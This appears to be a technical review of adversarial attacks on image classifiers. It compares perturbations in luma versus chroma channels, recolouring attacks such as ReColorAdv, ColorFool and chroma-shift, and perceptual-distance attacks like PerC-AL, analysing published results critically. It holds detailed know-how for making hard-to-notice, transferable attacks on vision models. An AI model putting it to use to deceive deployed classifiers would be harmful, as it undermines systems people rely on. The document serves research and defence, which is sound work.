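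### How much does removing colour noise save?

Aksoy and Temizel instead started with an ordinary RGB attack and reduced its colour noise. They tested three attacks on three networks with 1,000 photographs, adjusting the strength to try to make every attack succeed. Reducing the colour noise lowered the L2 distance by an average of 22%.

That figure includes the effect of fading the noise towards the edges of the picture, which shortens the perturbation even when the colour factor $\alpha$ is 1. We can separate the two effects using their published distances. The table gives the reduction in L2 distance compared with the original attack.

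| Attack and network | Edge fading only ($\alpha=1$) | Best $\alpha$ | Luma only ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Inception v3 | 22% | 22% ($\alpha=1$) | 48% longer |
| FGSM, Inception-ResNet v2 | 8% | 23% ($\alpha=0.2$) | 11% |
| FGSM, ResNet-50 | 26% | 41% ($\alpha=0.2$) | 37% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Inception v3 | 13% | 22% ($\alpha=0.4$) | 18% |
| Carlini and Wagner, Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.2% | 6% ($\alpha=0.6$) | 2% |
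| Carlini and Wagner, ResNet-50 | 11% | 12% ($\alpha=0.8$) | 8% |
| Momentum BIM, Inception v3 | 1% | 24% ($\alpha=0.2$) | 23% |
| Momentum BIM, Inception-ResNet v2 | 10% | 22% ($\alpha=0.2$) | 22% |
| Momentum BIM, ResNet-50 | 17% | 26% ($\alpha=0.2$) | 26% |

Edge fading alone accounts for 12 of the 22 percentage points. Compared with $\alpha=1$, the best colour factor shortens the perturbation by a further 11% on average, but that figure uses the best of six settings, chosen after the results were known. Using $\alpha=0.2$ everywhere would have shortened it by about 7%.

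Removing all the colour noise was never the best choice, but it beat keeping it all in seven of the nine cases. For the momentum attack, it came within about 1% of the best distance. It did much worse only for FGSM on Inception v3, where the luma-only perturbation was nearly twice as long as the one with full colour noise.

The method improved even Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is surprising because that attack already minimises L2 distance. Aksoy and Temizel suggest that a minimum found in RGB may not be optimal in YUV, but they measured the distances in RGB, and no change of colour space can shorten the shortest RGB perturbation. The original search must therefore have stopped before reaching the minimum. This is clear on ResNet-50, where the attack's average distance was 8.09, while the momentum attack fooled the same network at 0.39. Part of the apparent benefit of reducing chroma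 therefore comes from correcting poorly tuned baselines.

The FGSM rows have a different problem, which is that the noise is so strong that it is plainly visible with or without its colour. FGSM needs a huge budget to fool the network on the hardest images, and its distances of about 40 correspond to typical changes of 20 to 27 levels per colour value. The momentum attack provides the best evidence, and it favours luma over full colour noise by 11% to 23%. All these distances are in RGB L2, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that the images look better.

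### One channel at a time

Sielmann plotted attack success against two perceptual metrics, which is much closer to the comparison an attacker needs. He computed perturbations for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with BIM on a ResNet and tried them on a DenseNet, another convolutional network, so these are transfer attacks. In three series of runs he raised the budget of a single channel and left the other two at zero, and in a fourth he raised all three together. He ran all four series on JPEG coefficients, with budgets relative to each coefficient, and again on YCbCr pixel values, with absolute budgets.

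When distortion was measured with CIEDE2000, the luma attack was the most efficient, and changing one chroma channel alone hardly affected the DenseNet's accuracy. With LPIPS, the luma and all-channel attacks were much closer in efficiency, and the all-channel attack was slightly more efficient when applied to JPEG coefficients. Attacks on the chroma channels alone were far less efficient under both metrics.

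The success rates in the two plots come from the same attacks, so only the measured distances differ. CIEDE2000 assigns larger distances to chroma changes, relative to luma changes, than LPIPS does. The tests against human judgments don't show which metric is more accurate for pixel-sized colour noise. CIFAR-10 images also have to be enlarged before LPIPS can score them, which may affect how it weights fine noise.

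Sielmann reports that FGSM with an ordinary RGB budget of 8 levels gives a pooled CIEDE2000 distance of 187 on these images. That is a typical difference of 5.8 per pixel, which is visible at a glance by the usual rule of thumb. His curves extend to a pooled distance of 400, or 12.5 per pixel. An attacker who wants to stay hidden cares about the left end of the plot, where all the success rates are low.

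Sielmann also tested mixtures, since the best attack might be neither luma alone nor an equal split. He fixed the luma budget at 0.25 or 0.5 and raised the chroma budgets from zero until they matched it. For comparison, he kept chroma at zero and raised luma instead. For the same increase in CIEDE2000 distance, adding luma always strengthened the attack more than adding chroma. With LPIPS as the distance measure, adding chroma was slightly better, at least on the undefended network.

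He also compared a luma-only pixel attack with ordinary RGB attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Both change pixel values directly, so the comparison doesn't depend on JPEG coefficients or relative budgets. Under CIEDE2000, the luma attack was the most efficient of all the attacks he tried and the RGB attack the least. Under LPIPS, the two differed little in efficiency on the undefended network. The choice of metric therefore affects the comparison at least as much on full-sized photographs as on CIFAR-10.

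### Why a little chroma can help

The best colour factor in Aksoy and Temizel's tests was never zero, yet luma alone won in Sielmann's CIEDE2000 plots. A simple model accounts for both results. Suppose an attack changes luma by $y$ and one chroma channel by $c$, and both changes are small. The classifier's loss then rises by about $g_Y\,y+g_C\,c$, where $g_Y$ and $g_C$ are its sensitivities to one level of each. Suppose also that the metric combines the changes as a sum of squares, $D^2=a\,y^2+b\,c^2$, as L2 and CIEDE2000 roughly do. For a given distance $D$, the loss rises most when

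$$\frac{c}{y}=\frac{g_C}{g_Y}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

The best amount of chroma perturbation is zero only if the classifier ignores chroma completely. Because the distance squares the chroma change, a small change adds almost nothing to the distance but still increases the loss.

The best amount of chroma change depends on $a/b$. On flat mid-grey, raising luma by 8 levels gives a CIEDE2000 distance of 2.9, and raising Cb by 8 levels gives 8.9, so $a/b$, the squared ratio of these distances, is about 0.11. In RGB L2 the distances are 13.9 and 14.4, so $a/b$ is about 0.93. Suppose the classifier is half as sensitive to a level of Cb as to a level of luma. Under CIEDE2000, the best Cb change is then about 5% of the luma change and raises the loss by about 1% compared with luma alone. Under L2, it is 47% of the luma change and raises the loss by 11%.

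An advantage of 1% would be too small to see in a success-distance curve and hard to achieve in a real attack. A sign-based attack changes every chroma value in its budget, including those that barely affect the classifier, and rounding removes small changes to JPEG coefficients. Luma-only attacks may therefore be the practical optimum under CIEDE2000, even though the ideal attack would include a small colour change.

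The model simplifies by treating every pixel alike and assuming that luma and chroma contribute separately to the distance. CIEDE2000 gives less weight to chroma differences in saturated regions, so the best allocation there would include more chroma.

### Does luma transfer better?

Wu and colleagues wanted perturbations that work on networks the attacker has never seen. They kept 90% of the luma coefficients and 5% of those in each chroma channel, and report that this improved transfer by 11.7% on average. They added their method to five existing attacks, computed the perturbations on three older convolutional networks, and tested them on six other networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

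The perturbations compared in that headline figure are unequal, because the method also triples the L-infinity limit to make up for the coefficients it discards. The new attack may transfer better simply because it is stronger.

Some of their own controls are relevant to this question. The table shows fooling rates for attacks computed on a ResNet-50 with SI-NI-FGSM, a momentum method that also averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image. The middle column gives the rates for masks that keep coefficients at random.

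| Target network | Original attack | Random mask | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.2% | 36.7% | 49.9% |
| VGG-11 | 35.4% | 61.5% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.9% | 49.3% | 64.1% |
| Inception v4 | 24.1% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 13.4% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.0% | 10.1% | 11.2% |

Here the random mask beat the original attack on five of the six networks, although Wu and colleagues write that random masks did not match even the original attacks. On VGG-11 it produced 26 of the 33.5 points of improvement. If the random masks used the same channel shares and the same raised limit, much of the gain came from those two changes rather than from the choice of frequencies. The table doesn't show how much came from the larger limit and how much from the preference for luma. But with the plain momentum attack, the same kind of random mask helped only on VGG-11, so a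 larger limit isn't enough by itself.

Their sweep over channel shares is a better test of allocation. They held the total share at one third, so the L-infinity limit stayed constant, and moved luma's share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Fooling rates rose consistently as luma's share grew. Raising the share of Cb or Cr instead lowered fooling rates at a similar pace.

Even here the perturbations may differ in size. If the red, green and blue signs agree as often as Pestana and colleagues' figures imply, an RGB attack starts with more luma than chroma, and keeping all the luma leaves a perturbation with about 1.5 times the L2 length left by keeping half of each chroma channel. If the signs are independent, the difference is only about 7%. The sweep therefore shows that luma is the more effective channel at a fixed limit per colour value, but not how much of that advantage would remain at equal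 distance.

Wu and colleagues stopped at 0.9 instead of 1 because they consider luma changes more noticeable to people, while Aksoy and Temizel recommend luma because they consider coloured noise more distracting. Each view has some support, since the eye resolves fine colour detail poorly but CIEDE2000 gives heavy weight to chroma changes on grey. Neither group measured which effect is stronger for adversarial noise.

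### An attack that left luma alone

*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) tested the opposite allocation, on the expectation that changes in colour would be harder to notice because people are more sensitive to changes in brightness. It took FGSM's perturbation for 100 CIFAR-10 images, converted it to YUV, set the luma part to zero and converted it back. The resulting attack generally failed to fool the small convolutional network used in the test.

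They suggested that the conversion between RGB and YUV scrambles the perturbation like a hash function, but it can't, because it is a fixed linear map that another linear map undoes exactly. A more likely reason is that removing the luma left little of the perturbation. Wherever FGSM moves all three colours in the same direction, the change is pure luma, so removing the luma leaves nothing. By the calculation above, this would erase the perturbation in a quarter of the pixels if the signs were independent, and in about half at the correlation that Pestana and colleagues' figures imply. The remaining perturbation is weaker and lies in channels to which the network may respond less.

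Their second version changed only the pixels where the signs disagree, and left those pixels' luma changes in place. It produced adversarial images, but the researchers thought the coloured speckle looked worse than the noise from plain FGSM. They then changed only pixels where all three signs agree, which keeps chroma roughly constant, and only in detailed parts of the picture. Some images improved and others got worse, especially those with few detailed areas to hide the noise in. Only the researchers judged the images, and they gave no counts. They also changed two things at once, so the mixed result is weak evidence about luma itself.

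Colour may still be useful to an attacker, even though the first version failed. Running a one-step attack and then removing its luma is a poor way to find the best colour change, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) succeeded by shifting only the chroma channels.

### Do classifiers see mostly shape and texture?

All these studies offer much the same explanation for luma's advantage. Classifiers recognise objects by shape and texture, and most of that information is in the brightness channel. Sielmann illustrates this with the three separate channels of a photograph, where the luma picture is sharp and recognisable while the chroma pictures are blurry patches.

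Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid disrupted only the overall outline. They removed texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

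A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the overall outline broken up, but only 28% when small pieces of the image were shuffled to disrupt local shape. No other test, including removing colour, lowered its accuracy as much. Human participants kept 76% in the local-shape test. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, contrary to the earlier belief that they depend on texture. This correction makes little difference to the choice of channel, because edges and surface detail are both mostly in luma.

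This explanation is incomplete, however, because a network can rely more on one cue while being more sensitive to small changes in another. Suppose a linear unit gives luma a weight of 1 and chroma a weight of 3, and that in ordinary photographs luma varies by 50 levels and chroma by 10. Luma then contributes 50 units of variation to the output and chroma 30, so removing colour does less damage and a greyscale test would rank luma first. Yet one extra level of chroma moves the output three times as far as one extra level of luma, so an attacker measuring the size of a change in levels would prefer to alter chroma.

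The evidence therefore comes from the attack experiments, and the shape explanation makes their results more plausible. Sielmann's single-channel chroma attacks were weak, which suggests that the networks he tested don't compensate for faint colours with large weights, or not by enough to offset the perceptual distance the change adds under CIEDE2000 or LPIPS.

The explanation also suggests that a luma-heavy budget could be a poor choice against a medical classifier, even if it works on photographs of dogs and cars. Burgert and colleagues tested other kinds of images and found that medical-imaging models emphasise colour, while remote-sensing models rely more on texture.

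### Tests on newer networks

There is little evidence on how ConvNeXt and vision transformers respond to luma and chroma, although both have been standard choices for several years. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with a modernised design, while vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare them with one another.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. With the momentum attack computed on a ResNet-50, the method raised the fooling rate from 16.6% to 17.8% on ConvNeXt and from 10.3% to 12.0% on ViT-B/16, compared with a rise from 43.0% to 65.7% on VGG-11. Attacks computed on an old convolutional network transfer badly to a transformer in any case, so the small gains don't necessarily mean that luma matters less to newer networks. In relative terms, the gain on ViT-B/16 (17%) was also slightly larger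 than on ResNet-152 (14%). A white-box attack on the transformer, one channel at a time, would be far more informative.

If luma's advantage comes from a heavy dependence on fine local detail, it may be smaller in networks that rely less on such detail. Results from Burgert and colleagues suggest that some modern networks do rely less on it. When they shuffled small pieces of the images, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, compared with 28% for the basic ResNet-50. But EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvMixer models still depended strongly on local shape, and the study included no attacks.

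*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial CIFAR-10 images to test which spatial frequencies make an attack work against three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B. Most of the attacks' strength came from low and middle frequencies. Colour in photographs also varies mostly at low frequencies, so perturbing chroma might be more efficient against a transformer than against the networks Sielmann used. This is speculation, because the filtering did not separate luma from chroma.

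Attack designers still use luma-only perturbations. *Efficient and transferable reversible adversarial attacks* (2025) builds Y-channel versions of FGSM, BIM and PGD into a method that lets an image's owner recover the original exactly. It reports high visual quality and strong transfer across several models. But the method also combines several source networks to improve transfer, so the results don't isolate the effect of the channel choice.

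## Can colour changes alone fool a classifier unnoticed?

Colour changes alone can fool most image classifiers if the attacker has full access to the network, and some of these changes are hard to notice. One such attack produced its chosen wrong label on 95% of photographs while leaving luma almost unchanged. An ordinary pixel attack succeeded more often at a similar measured distance, so this result does not make chroma the better channel to perturb. The successful colour attacks recolour the whole picture consistently or shift existing colours slightly, unlike the chroma noise that did poorly in Sielmann's tests.

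### One recolouring for every pixel

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which uses a single function $r$ to replace every colour $c$ in an image with $r(c)$. Two pixels that match before the attack still match afterwards, so outlines and shading survive. People may not notice if every red becomes slightly lighter, but the change would look like grain if each pixel changed independently.

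The attack stores $r$ as a grid of points $g_j$ in colour space and interpolates between them for all other colours. It then adjusts the grid to minimise

$$f(r(x))+\lambda\sum_{j,k\ \text{neighbours}}\big\lVert (r(g_j)-g_j)-(r(g_k)-g_k)\big\rVert_2\quad\text{with}\quad |r(g_j)_i-g_{j,i}|\le\varepsilon_i .$$

Here $f$ is the penalty from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The sum keeps $r$ smooth by penalising similar colours that move in different directions. The budget is the set of bounds $\varepsilon_i$, which limit how far any colour may move along each axis of the colour space.

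Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV, a colour space related to CIELAB. In both spaces, equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. CIELUV has a lightness axis, L, and two colour axes, U and V, which differ from the U and V of YUV. In one example, the RGB version of the attack left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more realistic.

The size of the colour budget is unclear. Each bound is 0.06 on axes scaled from 0 to 1. Lightness spans 100 units, so it can change by 6. U and V each span 200 units in the published scaling, so each can change by 12, but the paper gives the limit as 3. A colour could therefore move up to 18 units overall under the scaling, or about 7 under the stated limit.

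The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under ReColorAdv and other attacks. "Noise" is an ordinary L-infinity attack with a bound of 8/255, and "shifts" come from stAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly. TRADES is a training method that penalizes changes in a network's output under small perturbations.

| Network | No attack | ReColorAdv | Noise | ReColorAdv and noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
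| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Trained on noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Trained on all three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

Recolouring alone was weaker than noise against every network, including those trained to resist noise. It was most useful when combined with noise. The TRADES network classified 84.4% of images correctly before any attack, 59.2% after recolouring and 53.6% after noise, so at least 28.4% of images must have withstood both attacks when applied separately. Only 22.0% withstood the combined attack, which therefore fooled the network on some images that neither attack could alone.

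The combined attack also has a larger budget, since it can recolour a pixel and then add noise to it. To allow for this, Laidlaw and Feizi varied both bounds and plotted the error rate against LPIPS. A mixture of recolouring and noise gave the lowest LPIPS for a given error rate. This supports spreading the budget over different kinds of change, but it is little evidence about chroma, because ReColorAdv can also alter lightness.

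A test with greyscale networks suggests that the lightness changes matter a great deal. These networks discard colour before classifying, so only the lightness changes in ReColorAdv's recolouring could affect their output. The attack still cut the accuracy of an undefended greyscale network from 88.3% to 4.1%.

### Moving chroma between neighbouring pixels

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that does leave luma alone. It converts the image to YUV, keeps Y, and gives each pixel the U and V values from a nearby point. Optimisation chooses the displacement $(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)$ for each pixel. The chosen point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four around it:

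$$U'(i,j)=\sum_{(p,q)}U(p,q)\,\big(1-|p-i-\Delta_i|\big)\big(1-|q-j-\Delta_j|\big),\qquad Y'=Y,$$

and likewise for V. If a pixel has a U value of 20 and its right-hand neighbour has 60, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives it a value of 30.

Each new chroma value lies between values already present nearby in the picture. In a clear blue sky, neighbouring pixels have the same chroma, so the attack changes nothing. At the edge of a red car, the chroma may jump by dozens of levels from one pixel to the next, so a tiny displacement can cause a large change, but only along a border where viewers already expect one. The attack therefore needs neither a limit on an Lp norm nor a smoothness term. A stricter version keeps every displacement below one pixel in each direction.

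The researchers tested both versions on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, where any wrong label counted as a success, and on an Inception v3 network for larger photographs, where the attack had to produce a chosen label.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | LPIPS | DISTS | Photographs: success | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma shift, below one pixel | 88.8% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 86.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
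| Chroma shift, no limit | 98.1% | 0.009 | 0.023 | 96.1% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| stAdv | 97.3% | 0.021 | 0.048 | 98.8% | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.009 |

Shifting only chroma produced less than half the LPIPS distance of stAdv, which also shifts luma. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack matched the stricter chroma shift on both distance measures and succeeded on every image, so it was the more efficient of the two.

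On the photographs, the chroma shift had a lower average LPIPS than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the averages cover only successful attacks. The stricter version of the chroma shift failed on 13% of images, which its average leaves out, while Carlini and Wagner's average includes every image. The missing images would need an average LPIPS of about 0.046, nearly six times that of the others, to raise the chroma shift's average to Carlini and Wagner's 0.013. The advantage may therefore be real, although the two attacks are almost level on DISTS.

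The tests also left out images with little colour (97 of the 1,000 photographs and 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images). In *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, Aydin and Temizel (2023) repeated the attack on the photographs without this filter. With no limit on displacement, the attack reached the chosen label on 95.0% of images when it moved Cb and Cr, 95.7% when it moved CIELAB's $a^*$ and $b^*$, and 100% when it moved all three RGB channels.

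The Cb and Cr attack succeeded less often when Aydin and Temizel set stricter requirements. With displacements below one pixel and a confidence margin of 10, it worked on only 47.0% of images, compared with 99.7% for the RGB attack. They attribute much of this drop to JPEG compression. Many of the photographs had already undergone chroma subsampling, which leaves neighbouring pixels with nearly the same chroma, so a short displacement changes the colours very little. They therefore suggest subsampling as a defence.

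Most of the failures were on grey or nearly single-coloured pictures. About 3% of the photographs were entirely grey, and no chroma shift can change those. Visible flaws also appeared at some borders between red and grey, where the new chroma pushed RGB values out of range. Clipping those values also changes the luma, so the attack does not always preserve brightness exactly.

At the higher confidence margin and with no limit on displacement, the average LPIPS was 0.019 for the Cb and Cr attack and 0.327 for the RGB attack. This seventeenfold gap overstates the benefit of avoiding luma, because Aydin and Temizel removed the term that stAdv uses to make neighbouring pixels move together. Without it, an attack on RGB breaks up edges. They removed the term to give both attacks the same form, which is reasonable, but anyone who wanted a discreet RGB attack would keep it.

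### What 77 observers noticed

The 2021 work included a small observer study with 77 participants and ten photographs. Each participant saw an original beside an identical copy, a chroma-shifted version or a stAdv version, and said whether the two were the same or the second was slightly distorted. Participants had no time limit.

Participants answered "the same" for 87.0% of the identical pairs, 77.5% of the chroma-shifted pairs and 50.5% of the stAdv pairs. Since people sometimes report differences that do not exist, the rate for identical pairs is the right baseline. Suppose that people who notice a change always report it, and that everyone else answers as they would for an identical pair. The share who noticed is then

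$$1-\frac{77.5}{87.0}\approx 11\%$$

for the chroma shift and about 42% for stAdv. (The paper gives a total of 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310, and the percentages fit that larger number.)

By this estimate, about one viewer in nine could see the chroma shift when given the original for comparison and unlimited time. That is a good result for the attack, but the study used only ten photographs, and its published example uses the stricter version, which fails more often. The study shows that changing chroma is less visible than changing whole pixels. It included no images from Carlini and Wagner's attack or from a luma-only attack, so it doesn't show whether changing chroma is also less visible than adding a small amount of luma noise.

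### Why did chroma noise do so much worse?

Sielmann found that noise in one chroma channel hardly affected a classifier, and an attempt to strip the luma from FGSM's perturbation also failed. The chroma shift differs from both attacks in several ways, so its results do not necessarily contradict theirs.

Chroma noise adds new colours wherever its bound allows, including smooth areas where viewers can easily see them. A fixed bound also limits the noise at strong edges, where a larger change might go unnoticed. Shifting the chroma channel slightly can make large changes at those edges and almost none elsewhere. So a chroma channel may suit small displacements even if it suits evenly bounded noise poorly.

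Sielmann's experiment was also a transfer test, whereas the chroma shift attacked the target network directly. Neither chroma-shift paper reports a transfer test. With full access and no fixed budget, an attacker can usually cause an error by changing either luma or chroma. Even against a ResNet-50 trained to resist PGD, the chroma shift without a displacement limit succeeded on 67% of images, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 68%.

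Neither chroma-shift paper compares a luma-only attack with a chroma-only one at equal distance, so they do not show which channel is more efficient. They also measured distance with LPIPS, DISTS and versions of SSIM rather than CIEDE2000, the metric under which Sielmann found the clearest advantage for luma. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* accepts that RGB attacks put most of their perturbation into luminance, and argues only that changes to the colour channels are enough to fool a network.

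### Large recolourings that look natural

Some attacks aim for a picture that looks genuine rather than one that stays close to the original. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) fixes the CIELAB lightness and shifts $a^*$ and $b^*$ by a constant amount within each region of the picture. A segmentation network first finds people, plants, sky and water. The attack leaves people unchanged and keeps plants, sky and water within natural colour ranges, while walls, curtains and other objects can take any colour. It tries random shifts, starting small and growing larger, until the classifier's prediction changes. The attacker needs only the classifier's output.

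ColorFool fooled a ResNet-50 on 91.7% of ImageNet photographs. The same images fooled a ResNet-18 34.8% of the time and AlexNet 59.2% of the time, while BIM's rates were 12.3% and 8.7%. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that random colour shifts transfer better to other networks because they are not closely fitted to one network's weights.

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) introduced a different method, cAdv, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. It gives a picture's lightness to a network that colours black-and-white photographs, then adjusts the colour hints until the result fools the classifier. Where the colouring network is confident, as with a grey road, the attack supplies the true colours as hints. It has more freedom with objects such as umbrellas, which come in many colours. The researchers noticed patches in which colour changed but luminance did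 not. Natural edges usually involve both changes, so the researchers suggest that classifiers may be vulnerable because such patches are rare in training data.

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report results that help show which of these attacks work through colour. They computed recolourings on Inception v3 and tested them on another network, VGG-19, both in colour and after converting the images to greyscale. Their success rates include images that VGG-19 misclassifies even without an attack (11.4% in colour and 26.7% in greyscale), so the table subtracts these errors.

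| Attack | Added errors, colour images | Added errors, greyscale images |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 8.5 points | 7.7 points |
| cAdv | 12.0 points | 1.1 points |
| ColorFool | 20.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 points | 11.2 points |

ReColorAdv keeps almost all of its effect when colour is removed, which fits its success against greyscale networks. cAdv loses nearly all of its effect, as expected of an attack that holds lightness fixed. ColorFool also holds lightness fixed, but clipping can alter it, and two colours with the same CIELAB lightness can still differ in luma. Natural Color Fool can change all three CIELAB coordinates, but most of its effect also depends on colour.

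These pictures can look natural but score badly on a distance metric because the metric measures how far they are from the original. Suppose an attack turns a beige wall pale blue. A viewer who has never seen the room has no reason to doubt the wall's colour. But if the wall fills half the picture and its colour shifts by 30 units in CIELAB, the root-mean-square difference per pixel is $30\sqrt{1/2}\approx21$, about three times the CIELAB distance of the plainly visible 15-level change on the green patch.

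Attack designers therefore often use NIMA, a neural network trained on human ratings that scores a picture without comparing it to the original. ColorFool's ImageNet pictures averaged 5.24 on NIMA, and the untouched photographs averaged 5.23. On a set of scene photographs, the recoloured versions scored higher than the originals, 5.22 against 5.02. The higher score may only mean that the recoloured versions were more colourful or attractive, since a pleasing picture can still look edited.

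Human judgments are less favourable to colour attacks. Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an original and an altered copy for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers chose the altered copy 42.7% to 47.6% of the time for different versions of cAdv, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. The figures were 50.6% for BIM and 49.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so pixel noise was harder to spot than recolouring. But cAdv transferred better. A second network gave the attack's chosen label to 28.6% of its images, compared with about 17% for the noise attacks. Fazlija and colleagues' raters noticed all three colour attacks they saw, including cAdv and Natural Color Fool, although those attacks were made against a defended classifier.

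Large changes to brightness can also look natural. *ALA* (2022) describes an attack that adjusts a picture's lightness with a smooth filter, much like a photographer correcting the exposure. A viewer who hasn't seen the original may find the new lighting as plausible as a blue wall.

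## What happens when an attack minimises a perceptual distance?

An attack that minimises a perceptual distance usually scores much better on that distance, but often makes a larger change in RGB. The best-known example had half the average CIEDE2000 distance of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its largest change to a colour value was twice as big. It is less clear whether people find the altered images harder to spot, because most researchers have judged these attacks by metrics alone.

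### The metric sets a price for each change

In a minimum-distance attack, the attacker can replace the Lp norm with any distance $D$ that has a usable gradient:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x,x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

An attack that minimises a perceptual distance does not need separate bounds for luma and chroma. The metric penalises some changes less than others, and the optimiser shifts the perturbation towards the less penalised changes.

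We can calculate this shift for small perturbations. Close to the original image, the distances in this section behave like the quadratic expression $\delta^{\top}M\delta$ or its square root. The matrix $M$ holds the cost of changing each colour value, alone and together with others. If $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss, the cheapest perturbation that raises the loss by a given amount is

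$$\delta\;\propto\;M^{-1}g .$$

The L2 norm weights changes to every colour value equally, so the perturbation follows the gradient. Under other metrics, if we ignore interactions between values, each value changes in proportion to its gradient divided by its weight.

The CIEDE2000 distance for a given pixel change varies widely across a picture. On flat mid-grey, if the classifier is equally sensitive to both channels, the best Cb change is only about a ninth of the luma change. On the vivid green patch, with equal sensitivity to blue and green, blue should change about 40 times as much as green. Minimising CIEDE2000 therefore favours changes to luma in grey areas and to the weaker colour channels in saturated ones, unlike perturbing luma alone.

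### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks on CIEDE2000. The first, PerC-C&W, keeps Carlini and Wagner's method and replaces the L2 term with the pooled colour difference:

$$\min_{x'}\; D_{00}(x,x')+\lambda f(x') .$$

Like the original attack, PerC-C&W needs a search to find a good weight $\lambda$. Zhao and colleagues tried five starting weights between 0.01 and 100, then refined the weight in up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps. With only three rounds of 100 steps, PerC-C&W's colour distance was only slightly lower than the original attack's (150 against 160), and its perturbations were twice as long in RGB.

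Their second attack, PerC-AL (for "alternating loss"), has no $\lambda$. At each step it works on only one of the two goals. For a target label $t$,

$$\delta_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\delta_k-\alpha_l\,\dfrac{\nabla_x J(x_k,t)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_k,t)\rVert_2} & \text{if } C(x_k)\neq t,\\[2ex] \delta_k-\alpha_c\,\dfrac{\nabla_x D_{00}(x,x_k)}{\lVert\nabla_x D_{00}(x,x_k)\rVert_2} & \text{if } C(x_k)=t .\end{cases}$$

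Until the image fools the network, each update moves it towards the target label without accounting for colour. After that, updates only reduce the colour distance. The network soon assigns the image a different label, and the cycle repeats. After each step the attack clips the image and rounds it to 8-bit values, but it keeps the unrounded $\delta$, so small steps can still add up. At the end it returns the successful image with the smallest colour distance.

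The DDN attack also alternates between strengthening and shrinking a perturbation. But DDN shrinks it by rescaling the whole thing, which preserves the proportions between channels and between regions. PerC-AL's colour step changes those proportions. At pixel $i$, the gradient of the pooled distance is

$$\frac{\Delta E_{00}(x_i,x'_i)}{D_{00}(x,x')}\;\nabla\Delta E_{00}(x_i,x'_i),$$

so the step removes most from pixels where the colour difference is already large and would fall quickly.

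The step sizes have to be chosen carefully. Zhao and colleagues reduced $\alpha_l$ from 1 to 0.01 and $\alpha_c$ from 0.5 to 0.05 over the run, so the first step is nearly as long as the finished perturbation, which averaged 1.13. Untargeted perturbations were about half as long, and for those they started $\alpha_c$ at 0.1.

The table shows the results of targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with each attack run at its largest step budget. Every attack reached the target label on every image, so the table compares them at the same success rate.

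| Attack | Steps | RGB L2 | Largest change, in levels | Pooled CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-AL | 1,000 | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's colour distance was half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, although its perturbations were 23% longer in RGB and their largest change was twice as big. It was also much faster than PerC-C&W, reaching a colour distance of 69.49 after 100 steps, almost as low as PerC-C&W's after 9,000.

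Dividing colour distance by L2 length roughly indicates how a perturbation is split between luma and chroma. The ratio is 124 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 51 for PerC-AL. On flat mid-grey, it would be about 53 for a pure luma change and 158 for a pure Cb change. PerC-AL's ratio is therefore close to that of luma noise on grey. Its perturbations may contain less chroma, or may have more of it in saturated areas, where it adds less colour distance. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the perturbation was unevenly spread over red, green and blue, but they didn't measure luma and chroma separately.

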